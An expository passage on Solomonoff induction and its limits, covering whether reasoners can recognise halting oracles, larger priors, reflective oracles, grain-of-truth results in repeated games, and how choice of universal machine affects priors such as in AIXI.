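A computable reasoner can't take full advantage of the short description of the ordered answers, because running the programs until k have halted takes longer than any computable time limit allows. The second part of Barzdins's lemma, as Daylight and colleagues give it, implies that for some lists of halting questions, any program that produces the first n answers within a given computable time limit needs a number of bits proportional to n. We could turn a computable predictor into such a program, with a length close to the predictor's total log loss. On those lists, every computable predictor therefore keeps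 losing at least a fixed average amount per answer, while the universal prior's total loss grows only like log n. A computable reasoner can still learn to trust the box, since this only requires comparing the box's answers with later observations.

### Sequences and bets that defeat the universal prior

Dai then looked for cases where a computable predictor does better than the universal prior. In the first, a being with a hypercomputer uses Putnam's construction to produce a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the universal prior's prediction. A predictor that always predicts 0 is right whenever the universal prior predicts 1. This happens infinitely often, because otherwise the sequence would eventually become all 1s, and the universal prior would come to predict 1. The computable predictor's lead in correct predictions therefore grows without limit.

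Yudkowsky answered that the guarantee concerns log loss, not the number of wrong guesses. One computable rival treats the sequence as tosses of a fair coin. If that hypothesis has a prior of 2⁻³⁰, the universal prior can lose at most 30 bits more than this rival in total. At each step, its probability for the correct bit falls short of 1/2, but the shortfalls add up to less than 11. They soon become tiny, so the reasoner is nearly undecided each time it is wrong. Yudkowsky also objected to judging a reasoner by its performance against a smarter adversary, since such an adversary could defeat any decision process.

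This answer protects the claim about prediction, but the reasoner can still lose money. If it must bet a dollar at even odds on every bit, it loses a dollar each time, even if it only slightly prefers the side it bets on.

Dai's next example uses the busy beaver numbers and needs no adversary. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. These numbers grow faster than any computable function, since a program that could compute an upper limit for each one could solve the halting problem by running machines for that many steps. Dai's sequence consists of BB(1) ones, a zero, BB(2) ones, a zero, BB(4) ones, a zero, and so on, doubling the number of states each time. The first three runs have 1, 6 and 107 ones, and the fourth is too long for any physical player to finish.

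In every round the player chooses between a bet on 0, which pays one dollar only if the next bit is 0, and a bet on 1, which pays 2⁻¹⁰⁰ dollars whatever the bit is. Someone who knows how the sequence works can't calculate when the next zero will come, but can prove that always betting on 1 is better than always betting on 0, because after the first few runs the small payments between zeros add up to far more than a dollar. Dai argued that no other computable strategy does better than always betting on 1.

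An agent with the universal prior does worse. It assigns a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to a zero in any round that has a short enough description in terms of the earlier runs, such as when the current run is exactly twice as long as the last one. In those rounds it bets on 0 and gives up the certain payment. The round in which the zero comes takes more than 100 bits to describe, so the agent misses it. Such mistakes recur in every run, and the total shortfall grows without limit. To answer the objection that these mistakes become extremely rare, Dai described a similar sequence in which each run is at most about 2¹⁰¹ longer than the one before.

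Dai's example shows that there is no guarantee for bets similar to the one for log loss, even though the person starts out knowing what the sequence is and the agent has to learn it from the data. The log-loss guarantee also covers computable rivals that start with extra knowledge. Giving extra probability to rounds with short descriptions reduces the agent's log loss when a zero finally comes, but in this game it also leads the agent to accept bets that lose.

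The example also shows how a computable agent can use probabilities it can't compute. Suppose an agent believes the next bit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101) dollars. The expected payoff is BB(101)/BB(100), which is more than one dollar because busy beaver numbers increase. The agent can prove this and choose the bet over a guaranteed dollar without calculating either number. Dai thought the agent's probability should count as a real belief, even though nobody could write it out as a decimal.

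Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion, suggested calling such a probability distribution incompletely specified, because the agent's logic can prove only some facts about it. He found it hard to see how an agent would act without knowing the values involved. An agent can choose between two options if it can prove that one is better, but Dai acknowledged that it often couldn't. It would then need a theory of how to handle uncertainty about mathematics, which Dai did not have.

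Dai pointed out that Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine already uses a similar idea. It is a design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Dai wanted a machine that would also look for changes that were likely to help. These examples don't contradict Yudkowsky's claim about log loss, but they show that a programmer might have good reasons to build something other than an approximation to the universal prior.

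### Two meanings of belief

In one sense, believing in an oracle means relying on its answers to predict what we will observe. A reasoner with the universal prior can do this, and so can many computable reasoners. They can come to think it highly probable that nobody will ever see a program halt when the oracle's answer was that it won't.

In another sense, believing in an oracle means holding that the box is right about every program, including those that nobody will ever run long enough to check. The universal prior gives the complete list of correct answers a probability of zero because no program prints that list, and it has no other way to express the idea. Dai had this failing in mind when he wrote in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* that an agent with this prior could never realize that the prior was wrong. Demski accepted that no computable prior could strictly outpredict the universal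 prior, but he hoped to find one with other useful properties, such as explicitly recognizing a halting oracle given strong enough evidence.

A computable reasoner can store the sentence "This box answers every halting question correctly" and give it a positive prior. Calculating the likelihoods is harder, because the sentence implies a definite answer for every program and the reasoner has no general method for finding that answer. Taranovsky's *On Physical Church-Turing Thesis* raises the same problem about constants of nature. If a constant appeared to equal a particular uncomputable number, data alone could not show that it was exactly that number, because we can compare a theory with data only if we can compute what the theory predicts.

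The reasoner can get around this for one question at a time. Suppose it thinks a program has an even chance of halting, and the box answers "halts". The reasoner learns nothing yet about whether the box is an oracle or is guessing. If the program does halt a year later, the odds of an oracle against guessing double, so 67 such checks would be as strong evidence as the time-loop box's 67 correct printouts. A computable reasoner can therefore come to believe the sentence, at least if the only alternative is guesswork.

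### An oracle or a very large computer

A more serious alternative is that the box contains an ordinary computer much better than ours. In 1958 the American logician Martin Davis asked how we could ever rule out that visitors from space might bring us a device that computes an uncomputable function. In *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007) treated such a device as a black box that we can study only through its answers. They concluded that a finite set of tests can show that the device is not an oracle, but never that it is one.

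The logician Harvey Friedman had already told a similar story in *Crystal Ball Theory* (2004). People find a crystal ball in the Nevada desert with a message from "Hyperaliens", who guarantee its first thousand answers about whether Turing machines with up to 100 instructions halt. Because of the size limit, a finite table could contain every answer, so the ball need not be a hypercomputer in the strict sense. Davis noted in *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"* (2004) that the limit removes the usual conceptual problems but leaves others. He described a machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. He asked whether anyone would accept the answer "does not halt" from the ball as a proof of the conjecture.

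Timothy Chow (2004) added a second group of aliens to the story. They warn us that the first group are charlatans who have studied our mathematics and stored the answers to everything we can check. The second group instead offers us an ordinary computer 10¹⁰⁰ times more powerful than ours. Chow saw no real difference between believing one group and believing the other.

In *Crystal Ball Theory/more* (2004), Friedman replied that random tests could rule out this kind of cheating. He later described a possible testing programme in which mathematicians agree on a hard type of problem with one case for every 100-bit number. They pick about a hundred cases at random and offer prizes for solutions, which take about a century on average to find, and the ball gives the right answer in every case.

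Such a result would support a weaker conclusion than Friedman drew. A ball that was wrong in 5% of cases would pass a hundred random tests only 0.6% of the time, so passing would show that the ball was nearly always right about problems of this type. But a ball that was wrong once in a million cases would almost certainly pass too. And since human mathematicians solved all the test cases, a sufficiently good ordinary theorem-proving program could have solved them as well.

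Hal Finney (2005) raised the same worry about Dai's aliens. If P equals NP, the box might contain a fast ordinary program for every problem in NP. Finney asked whether there were harder tests that such a program could not pass.

In one example from Leitsch and colleagues, we test a claim that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. We secretly pick one of them at random, shuffle its labels, and ask the box which one we picked. If the networks are the same, the box can only guess, so it has less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. Longer exchanges of this kind let a questioner with modest computing power check the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Similarly, Chow thought we could check with little effort whether a program halts within 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

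All these tests limit the size of the computation, so a large enough ordinary computer would pass them. A test for an oracle would need a way to check that a program never halts. Leitsch and colleagues show why the box can't always settle this by offering a proof. If a computable function of a program's length bounded the length of the proof needed, an ordinary computer could solve the halting problem by searching all proofs up to that length. Any fixed proof system also leaves some true answers unproved. Taranovsky, in *On Hypercomputation*, adds that to verify a full oracle, we would have to know that it still worked for programs with more symbols than the universe has atoms.

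Leitsch and colleagues suggest another clue. Suppose people have proofs of various lengths for a set of answers, and the box gives those answers in a time unrelated to the length of the proof. This would suggest that the box doesn't search for proofs as a computer would. It wouldn't verify that the box is a halting oracle, though, because a fast enough computer could finish every search in the time the box takes.

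In *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky took a stricter view of what observation can teach. He imagined a light in the sky that flashes the solutions to halting problems. He argued that because a mind could work out in advance how it would react to every possible pattern of flashes, seeing one could not justify new mathematical beliefs unless the mind already trusted the light. This seems too strong for answers we can later check, because a record of correct answers is a reason to trust the light, as with any instrument. The argument is more convincing for answers that no program run or proof will ever confirm.

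Whether finite evidence can separate an oracle from a very large computer also depends on the reasoner. Suppose an ideal reasoner has its own oracle and considers only whether the box is an oracle or a computer that gives up after some fixed but unknown number of steps. To be right about every program of up to 67 bits, the computer would have to run for longer than the slowest halting program among them. Under the universal prior, limits that large have a total probability of very roughly 2⁻⁶⁷, so correct answers for all these programs would favour an oracle by about 10²⁰ to 1. At one question per hour, asking about the programs in order would take more than 10¹⁶ years, but asking for the first 67 digits of Ω would take less than three days.

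A computable reasoner could ask for the same 67 digits, but it would have no practical way to check them. It can use an answer as evidence only after a finite run or proof has confirmed it, and an ordinary computer with enough time could have found any such answer. Some tests would require an absurdly large computer, and physics may then give good reasons to doubt that one could fit inside a box. But the confirmed answers are equally probable whether the box contains an oracle or a sufficiently powerful ordinary computer, so a computable reasoner who concludes that it is an oracle is relying on those physical reasons and on its prior.

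## Larger priors, and why none covers every describable world

The universal prior gives probability zero to the complete list of a halting oracle's answers. An ideal reasoner need not be a program, so its prior can include more worlds. Several proposed priors include worlds with halting oracles, but each leaves out other worlds we can describe.

### Programs with a halting oracle

The most direct extension keeps Solomonoff's weights but lets every program query a halting oracle while it runs. A short program can then query the oracle about each ordinary program in turn and print the answers, so a world with a halting oracle gets a positive prior. The extended prior also covers time-loop worlds that have consistent histories but no computable ones, because a program with an oracle can find such a history.

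The new list still leaves out any device that decides halting for programs with a halting oracle, since the standard proof applies to those programs too. We could add this device as a second-level oracle, but the list would then lack a third-level one. Dai rejected the approach for this reason in the post with the alien-box story. A prior built on any kind of computer gives probability zero to more powerful kinds.

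The reasoner's hypotheses also cannot compute the reasoner's own predictions. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, points out that if the hypotheses can use some deterministic oracle, the best predictor over them makes predictions that no program with that oracle can compute. A program with the next oracle up can compute them, but no such program can compute the predictions of the best predictor over programs with that stronger oracle.

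A reasoner could spread its prior over all the levels, with 1/2 for ordinary programs, 1/4 for programs with a halting oracle, 1/8 for the second level and so on. This still omits Hogarth's most powerful spacetime, where an observer could settle every statement of arithmetic, because no single level can do that. Adding an oracle for arithmetic starts a new series of levels above it.

### Programs that can correct their output

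*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, covers worlds with halting oracles without adding an oracle to the machine. In the universal prior, a program can never erase a bit it has printed. Schmidhuber also considered programs that can change their earlier output. Such a program describes a history if every bit eventually stops changing, even if nobody can tell when.

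A program of this kind can describe a halting oracle's answers. It writes a 0 for every program, runs them all in parallel, and changes a program's 0 to a 1 if that program halts, so each digit changes at most once. Schmidhuber used this to describe a universe with simple laws whose apparent randomness comes from the halting problem, and he admitted that its inhabitants might never detect the pattern. By a standard theorem, programs of this kind describe exactly the endless histories that an ordinary program with a halting oracle could print.

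Some of these programs keep changing a digit forever and so describe no history. Schmidhuber proved that no program can determine which ones do this, even if it can revise its answer for each one finitely many times. The prior obtained by running random programs of this kind is therefore not itself describable in his sense.

He therefore also studied a more limited machine, which may replace its output only with a string that comes later in alphabetical order, so its output always settles. The resulting prior dominates the universal prior, and a program can approximate its values but cannot determine how close the approximations are. This prior does much better than the universal prior on the digits of Chaitin's Ω. However many digits have appeared, the probability it gives them never falls below a fixed positive number, because one short program describes all of Ω by adding up the weights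 of programs as they halt.

But the restriction makes a world's prior depend on notation. If a box prints 1 for "halts" and 0 for "never halts", its complete list of answers has a positive prior. If it prints 0 for "halts" and 1 for "never halts", the program would have to change 1s to 0s, which the restriction forbids. No other program on this machine can describe the list either, so the same oracle has a prior of zero. Averaging the prior with a version that swaps 0s and 1s would fix this case, but other describable histories would still be missing.

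### Which classes contain a prior that dominates them

For any countable class of hypotheses, a weighted average of the members dominates every member. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, asked how hard such a prior is to compute. He compared seven classes, asking for each of the 49 ordered pairs whether some member of the first class dominates every member of the second, and reduced these questions to four basic cases. In the table, a measure is approximable if a program's estimates of its values converge to them, with no guarantee of how quickly.

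| Class | Does a member dominate the whole class? |
|---|---|
| Computable measures | No |
| Semicomputable semimeasures | Yes, the universal prior |
| Semimeasures of Schmidhuber's limited kind | Yes |
| Approximable measures | No |

Schmidhuber includes Hutter's proof of a version of the last result for priors on whole numbers. Suppose an approximable prior P dominates all the others.

1. Divide the numbers into blocks, where block n runs from n² up to but not including (n + 1)². Block 10, for example, contains the 21 numbers from 100 to 120.
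2. In each block, find the number to which P gives the least probability. In block 10, this is at most 1/21 of the block's total.
3. Define a new prior Q that gives this number n times as much probability as P does, and gives the rest of the block nothing. In block 10, Q uses at most 10/21 of the probability that P gave the block, so Q's probabilities add up to less than 1.

In block n, Q gives one number n times as much probability as P does. Since n has no limit, P does not dominate Q. The estimates of P keep changing, so the number that looks least probable in a block might switch forever between two that are nearly tied. The proof avoids this by keeping the old choice until the estimates have changed by a large enough factor, so Q is approximable too.

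The universal prior for programs with a halting oracle dominates every approximable measure, but it isn't approximable itself. Hutter adds that there is no largest class that an approximable prior can dominate. So there is no best list of possible worlds, even for a reasoner whose predictions we only need to approach by trial and error.

### Descriptions in set theory

Dai once proposed skipping all the levels of oracles by using the language of set theory, which can define nearly everything mathematicians study. Each description of an object adds to the object's probability, and shorter descriptions add more, much as shorter programs do in the universal prior. Dai explains that this measure covers all the oracles discussed so far because set theory can define each of them.

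The probabilities that the measure gives are harder to determine. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asked about the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers, and the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute it. Dai answered that the description should count towards whichever digit is correct, even if nobody can find out which. He compared this to P versus NP, which may also be unprovable although people have to make decisions that depend on it. Dai's answer assumes that the continuum hypothesis is either true or false, which some philosophers of mathematics doubt.

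Dai soon found a world that his measure leaves out, one with a device that decides whether any given statement of set theory is true. He thought such a world would exist as a set but have no finite description in the language of set theory.

### Lists of axioms

We could instead describe worlds by axioms and give each finite set of axioms a weight. No program can remove exactly the inconsistent sets, and most of the consistent ones have more than one model. The rules of the altered Game of Life are axioms, and each consistent history is a model of them. To predict anything, the reasoner also needs a rule for dividing probability among the models, as it did for time loops.

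In first-order logic, axioms can't even fully describe a halting oracle. Suppose they describe the whole numbers correctly and state that a box outputs "halts" exactly when a program halts. Like any fixed proof system, the axioms leave some true answers unproved, so for some program that runs forever, they have a model in which the box outputs "halts". In that model, the program stops after a "number" of steps that obeys the axioms but is larger than every ordinary whole number.

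Second-order logic can rule out these extra numbers because it can also refer to all sets of numbers. But no proof procedure finds all its consequences, and a similar ambiguity returns in set theory. In the discussion of *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a commenter imagined a device that approves a sentence if it is true in every structure that is a set. The axioms of set theory don't determine whether this device approves the sentence "The axioms of set theory are false." If the universe of sets is one of the smallest that satisfy the axioms, no set inside it satisfies them all, so the device approves the sentence. In a larger universe that also satisfies the axioms, some set does satisfy them all, so the device rejects the sentence.

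The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every mathematical structure exists physically. This list of worlds is larger than any of the others, and too large for each world to have a positive real-valued probability. A reasoner could use only the structures that have finite descriptions, which leads back to describing worlds with set theory or axioms. Tegmark has also considered allowing only computable structures, which would make the list similar to the universal prior's.

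### Dai's argument from Berry's paradox

"The smallest whole number not definable in fewer than twenty words" seems to define a number in eleven words. This is Berry's paradox, and Dai used it to argue that no prior can give every object with a short description a fairly high probability.

Let P be any prior on the whole numbers. At most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers can have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or more, so at least one of the numbers from 0 to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has a lower probability. Let x be the smallest such number. Suppose P takes 300 bits to describe, and the phrase "the smallest number with probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰" takes another 200 bits. Then x has a 500-bit description, and a prior that weighted all descriptions by length would give it at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. P gives it less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so P is not that prior. If we replace P with a prior that gives x a higher probability, the same argument applies to the new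 prior, with its own x.

If P took 5,000 bits to describe, this threshold would be too high for the argument to work, but we could choose a far lower one that is still easy to write. Dai used 1/3^^^3, where 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents of more than seven trillion 3s.

Abram Demski suspected that Dai's x was ill-defined. He thought its definition referred at once to every level of the logician Alfred Tarski's hierarchy of languages, in which each language can define truth for the ones below it. Dai replied that for any particular P, defining x takes at most one level above the language that defines P. This seems right, because the definition avoids the paradox that comes from referring to every possible definition. It refers only to one given prior, and so picks out a number.

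Demski also questioned whether description length alone should determine a prior. Dai answered with a second version of the argument, which needs only dominance. In a simplified form, for each n = 1, 2, 3, …, let xₙ be the smallest number to which P gives a probability below 4⁻ⁿ. A new prior gives 2⁻ⁿ to each xₙ, adding the amounts together if some of these numbers are the same. It gives xₙ more than 2ⁿ times as much probability as P does, so P does not dominate it. If we can define P at one level of Tarski's hierarchy, we can define the new prior at most one level higher.

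Hutter's proof is stronger where it applies, because his Q belongs to the same class as P, while Dai's new prior may belong to a higher class. Dai's argument is therefore compatible with the universal prior dominating its own class, but it rules out a describable prior that dominates every describable prior.

### Is x really a short description?

Several commenters on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* objected that the universal prior doesn't count "the smallest number with probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰" as a description of that number, x, because no program can use the phrase to find it. Under the universal prior, every program that prints x must be longer than 1,000 bits, since a shorter one would give x too much weight. The 500-bit description doesn't contradict this, because it is not a program.

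This shows that the universal prior meets its own standard, but Dai questioned that standard. He asked how we could rule out uncomputable physics that would let someone build a device to find x and show it to us. One such number would add little more than 1,000 bits to the reasoner's log loss. If a device printed x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on forever, the reasoner's loss could grow without limit compared with that of a reasoner that had the device on its list.

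Another commenter suggested that if we ever found such a device, we should redefine "computable" to include whatever it can do. People could do that, but a Bayesian reasoner can't add a hypothesis to its prior after seeing the evidence, so the suggestion amounts to giving up on a single prior that covers everything.

Schmidhuber used similar reasoning to prove that no program can describe the description length of every number. He uses "describe" in a broad sense, where a program's output only has to settle on the right answer eventually, and a number's description length is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Suppose some program could describe every number's description length. Then a short program could describe "the first number below 2 to the power of a million with the greatest description length". But describing that number takes about a million bits, because there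 are too few shorter programs to describe all the numbers below the limit. The short program would have far fewer bits, which is a contradiction.

### Tarski's theorem and the truth device

Tarski proved that no sufficiently rich language can define truth for its own sentences. If one could, we could use the definition to construct a sentence meaning, in effect, "This sentence is not true," which would be true if and only if it was not true.

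*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* applies this to priors. Suppose aliens offer us a device that reports whether any given sentence in some language L is true, and our prior covers only worlds that can be described in L. If L could describe all the device's answers, it could define truth in L as whatever the device answers yes to, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem. So no world in the prior contains the device, and its prior probability is zero. Dai thought a person would give the aliens' claim a small positive probability.

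One reply was that such a device might be incoherent, in which case its correct probability would be zero. If the device answers every question about the universe and is part of it, we can ask about a sentence that is true exactly when the device answers "no". Either answer would be wrong, so no world could contain the device. Dai replied that his device decides only the sentences of L, while a richer language describes the universe that contains it. A question about the device's own answers is not a sentence of L.

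The reply is correct about a device that decides all truths, including those about itself, and a reasoner loses nothing by leaving such a device out. Dai's device is more limited, so the reply doesn't work against it. A halting oracle that answers only questions about ordinary programs is coherent for the same reason.

Dai wanted a method that would give a positive prior to a truth device for any formal language, or else a good reason to give some of these devices zero. The other commenter replied that if we specify the set of languages that "any" covers, truth for all of them cannot be defined in any one of them. If the set is countable, a prior in a richer language could give each truth device a positive weight, but it would omit the device for the richer language.

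In the earlier discussion, Dai looked for a natural stopping point and suggested a language that contains every truth a computable mind can prove, since we could never prove anything beyond it. Demski replied that this would include every truth anyone can state in finitely many words, because for each one some program just prints it. The limit therefore excludes nothing, and the difficulty is knowing which of these programs to trust.

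These arguments apply to every prior we can formalize, so a missing world is not enough to disqualify one. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* noted that all such priors share the problem, and saw nothing better to do than treat the troublesome sequences as random. Dai agreed that the problem was general, and concluded that perhaps nobody can fully formalize learning from experience. But priors still differ in which worlds they cover, and this can give us a reason to prefer one to another. If we think a reasoner should be able to believe in a halting oracle, we have a reason to prefer Dai's set-theoretic measure to the universal prior, even though both are incomplete.

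### Reflective oracles

Putnam's argument uses a machine that computes what a reasoner expects and does the opposite. A reflective oracle makes this impossible in the one case where it would cause a contradiction. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this machine outputs 1 greater than p?" The machines can toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

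*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a machine that queries an oracle on whether the machine will output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the oracle returns yes and 1 if it returns no. An oracle that always returned the same answer would be wrong, because the machine would always output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. The only solution is for the oracle to return yes half the time. The machine then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, the case where random answers are allowed. Deutsch's rule treats a flip loop in the same way.

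Some machines may never output anything. The oracle assigns the probability of this happening to the output 0 or the output 1, or divides it between them, so every machine defines a proper probability measure. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle with all these properties exists, and Leike and colleagues showed that a program can approximate one by trial and error.

With such an oracle, a list of hypotheses can include the Bayesian reasoner that uses the list. Kusum describes a predictor that dominates every measure a machine with the oracle can produce, and is itself one of those measures. An opponent with the same oracle could try to write the opposite of the bit the predictor expects. But the opponent cannot always tell a prediction of exactly 1/2 from one slightly above or below it, and if it queries the oracle, the answer may be random. The predictor can therefore learn to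 treat the opponent's bits as coin tosses.

### A grain of truth

Game theorists had been looking for a class like this since 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players in a game that goes on forever. The players learn to predict one another if each gives the others' actual strategies a positive prior probability, which Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth. But a player's best response to a list of strategies is often not on the list, so the other players have no hypothesis for it.

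A small list of strategies can contain a best response to every mixture of its members. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher score in that round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose every strategy on the list cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is another strategy of the same kind. Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, breaks this property. A list of all possible strategies would contain every best response, but Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that this list is uncountable and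 that no strategy on it dominates the rest.

The strategies that machines with a reflective oracle can carry out form a much larger class that works. It contains every computable strategy and the best responses of Bayesian players who consider the whole class. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if such players know the rules of a repeated game, they come close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by being the only one to change strategy. If they also have to learn the rules, they may avoid risky experiments and never learn enough. The result then requires players who occasionally pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and act as if it were true.

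### What reflective oracles add and leave out

A reasoner with a reflective oracle can also allow for some uncomputable time-loop worlds. In the loop world based on Hanf's tiles, each program's digit must be the opposite of any 0 or 1 that the program prints when given its own text. A machine can use the oracle to check whether each program prints 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and write 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The answer is correct whenever the program prints a digit, and either digit is allowed if the program never prints one. The machine therefore always produces a consistent history, so a reasoner with the oracle, unlike one with the universal prior, gives the set of consistent histories a positive probability.

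Kusum proves that the reasoner can also learn a computable rule inside a world that is otherwise uncomputable. Suppose every second observation repeats the one before it, like the answers of the two boxes in the last section, and the other observations follow no computable pattern. The reasoner's list includes a hypothesis that copies the reasoner's predictions for the first box and predicts with certainty that the second will agree. By dominance, the reasoner can lose only a fixed number of bits more than this hypothesis. Their predictions differ only for the second box, so the reasoner must become nearly certain that it will agree with the first.

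This is less straightforward for the universal prior than the last section suggested. Kusum cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that the prior can fail to learn the rule if someone uses its predictions to choose the first box's answers. It does learn the rule if we rescale its predictions so that the probabilities it gives to 0 and 1 add up to 1.

But reflective oracles are not halting oracles. If a reflective oracle answers that a program is likely to output 1, the program may still run forever, because the oracle may have assigned the missing probability to 1. Leike and colleagues prove that no single machine can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* proves a similar result about an oracle that must correctly predict the output of any program that prints "true" or "false", but may guess if the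 program never stops. A commenter there adds that some reflective oracles are "low", meaning that the halting problem for programs with access to them is no harder than the ordinary one. A reasoner with a low oracle still assigns a prior of zero to the complete list of a halting oracle's answers.

Other reflective oracles contain more information, because they can encode it in their answers about programs that never stop. But a reasoner with any particular reflective oracle still gives zero probability to the complete answers of a device that determines, for every program that can access that oracle's exact probabilities, whether the program halts.

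## How much probability strange worlds should get

The smaller a hypothesis's prior, the more evidence it needs. With a prior of 10⁻²⁰, the time-loop box needed 67 correct printouts. With a prior of 2 to the power of minus one million, it would need a million, which would take about 2,700 years at one a day. A reasoner could therefore give time loops a nonzero prior, as Yudkowsky demands, and still never come to believe in one in practice. Under the universal prior, a hypothesis's probability depends partly on the language we write the programs in.

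### Translating between languages

Suppose Anna and Ben both use the universal prior but run their programs on different universal machines. Since Anna's machine is universal, some fixed program makes it behave exactly like Ben's. If this translator takes c bits, every program for Ben's machine becomes a program for Anna's that is c bits longer. For any data x, the two priors therefore satisfy

Anna's probability for x ≥ 2⁻ᶜ × Ben's probability for x

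This is a form of the invariance theorem, which is usually stated for the length of the shortest program that prints x. A 1,000-bit translator can make Anna's probability up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) times smaller than Ben's.

Such a factor has a limited effect on prediction, because Anna's total log loss can exceed Ben's by at most 1,000 bits. If her language puts the time-loop hypothesis at the full 1,000-bit disadvantage, she needs 1,000 more correct printouts than Ben, which takes two years and nine months.

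This reassurance holds only if Anna and Ben choose their machines before they see the data. Sterkenburg points out that if we start from a particular sequence and then choose two machines, the ratio between its probabilities under them can be anything. Someone who wants to believe in time loops can always find a machine on which a loop world that fits the data has a very short program. Even for machines chosen in advance, the two priors' predictions never converge on some sequences, although this has probability zero in a computable world.

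Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, worried that one machine might make heads more likely and another tails, when only one of them could be right. He concluded that some particular machine must underlie reality and hoped people would one day recognize it, though he admitted this seemed unlikely. The disagreement mattered to him because he took these probabilities to be facts about which worlds exist. If a prior is only a reasoner's starting point, two reasoners can have different priors without either being wrong.

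### A language built around constraints

A commenter on *Causal Universes* argued that once we weight descriptions by length, our remaining assumptions all lie in the choice of language, and that we have no special reason to choose Turing machines. For example, we could design a language in which every program is a list of rules and the machine finds a history that obeys them all. A program for a loop world would then not need instructions for listing and testing histories. If those instructions take 100 bits in an ordinary language, the new language raises the prior of a loop world by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰.

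The new language would not make loop worlds more probable than causal ones in general. "Each state follows from the one before" is also a rule about histories, so causal worlds have short descriptions in the new language too. The altered Game of Life no longer needs a description of how to search, but it still needs everything the ordinary game needs, plus a rule specifying which cell is looped and when, and that extra rule makes its description longer.

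A reasoner who can't decide between the two languages can average their priors. If each gets half the weight, loop worlds get a fair chance, and the reasoner loses at most one bit by not knowing which language is better. With a longer list of languages, the weights could be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but someone has to choose their order, which raises the original problem again.

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid having to choose a universal machine. As Leike and Hutter (2015) recount in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, he considered a process that moves at random from one universal machine to another, with moves more likely when the translator between the machines is shorter. He hoped to weight the machines by the process's stationary distribution, but it doesn't have one. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some reference machine,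 but then we have to choose the reference machine.

All this applies to languages that an ordinary computer can run. If a constraint language also covers endless histories, some of its rules will have only uncomputable solutions, as Hanf's tiles do. No translator can turn such a description into an ordinary program, so switching to the constraint language raises the prior of the world it describes from zero to a positive number.

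### When the evidence never arrives

Anna can recover from a poor choice of language because the printouts keep coming whatever she believes. A reasoner who has to act to get evidence may not be able to. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. It uses a universal prior to predict the results of its actions and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. They proved that a bad choice of the machine that defines this prior can make AIXI behave badly forever.

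Their main example is the dogmatic prior, which can be built around any computable rule of behaviour, with rewards between 0 and 1. It gives most of its weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule, but in which the agent gets zero reward forever after one violation. Suppose this world starts with 1,000 times the weight given to the agent's ordinary universal prior.

1. While the agent obeys, both hypotheses predict exactly the same observations, so the odds stay at 1,000 to 1.
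2. If the agent disobeyed, its expected reward would be below 1/1,000, because it would be almost certain of getting nothing.
3. The agent therefore obeys for as long as it expects more than 1/1,000 from obeying.

Following the rule can be worse than guessing at random, for example if the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly and the rule gets only every third bit right. Yet the odds of 1,000 to 1 amount to only ten bits. Breaking the rule once could correct the mistake, but the agent never breaks it.

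Strange worlds raise the same danger. Someone who thinks launching Ismael's rocket would probably destroy the world will not launch it, and so will never see the malfunctions that could reveal a time loop. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that exploring more can reduce the problem, for example by sometimes acting on a randomly picked hypothesis, as the game players in the last section did. But Leike and Hutter warn that an agent that explores enough to be sure of learning must take actions it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. So the size of a prior matters more when the evidence an agent sees depends on its actions, and a ten-bit disadvantage in the prior can be as hard to overcome as a thousand-bit one.

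### Approximations and Occam's razor

Sterkenburg recounts a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth posed in 2023 for defenders of the universal prior. They answer the objection that the prior depends on a language by saying that different versions will almost surely agree given enough data, and the objection that nobody can compute it by recommending a computable approximation. They can't rely on both replies, because two approximations may never agree.

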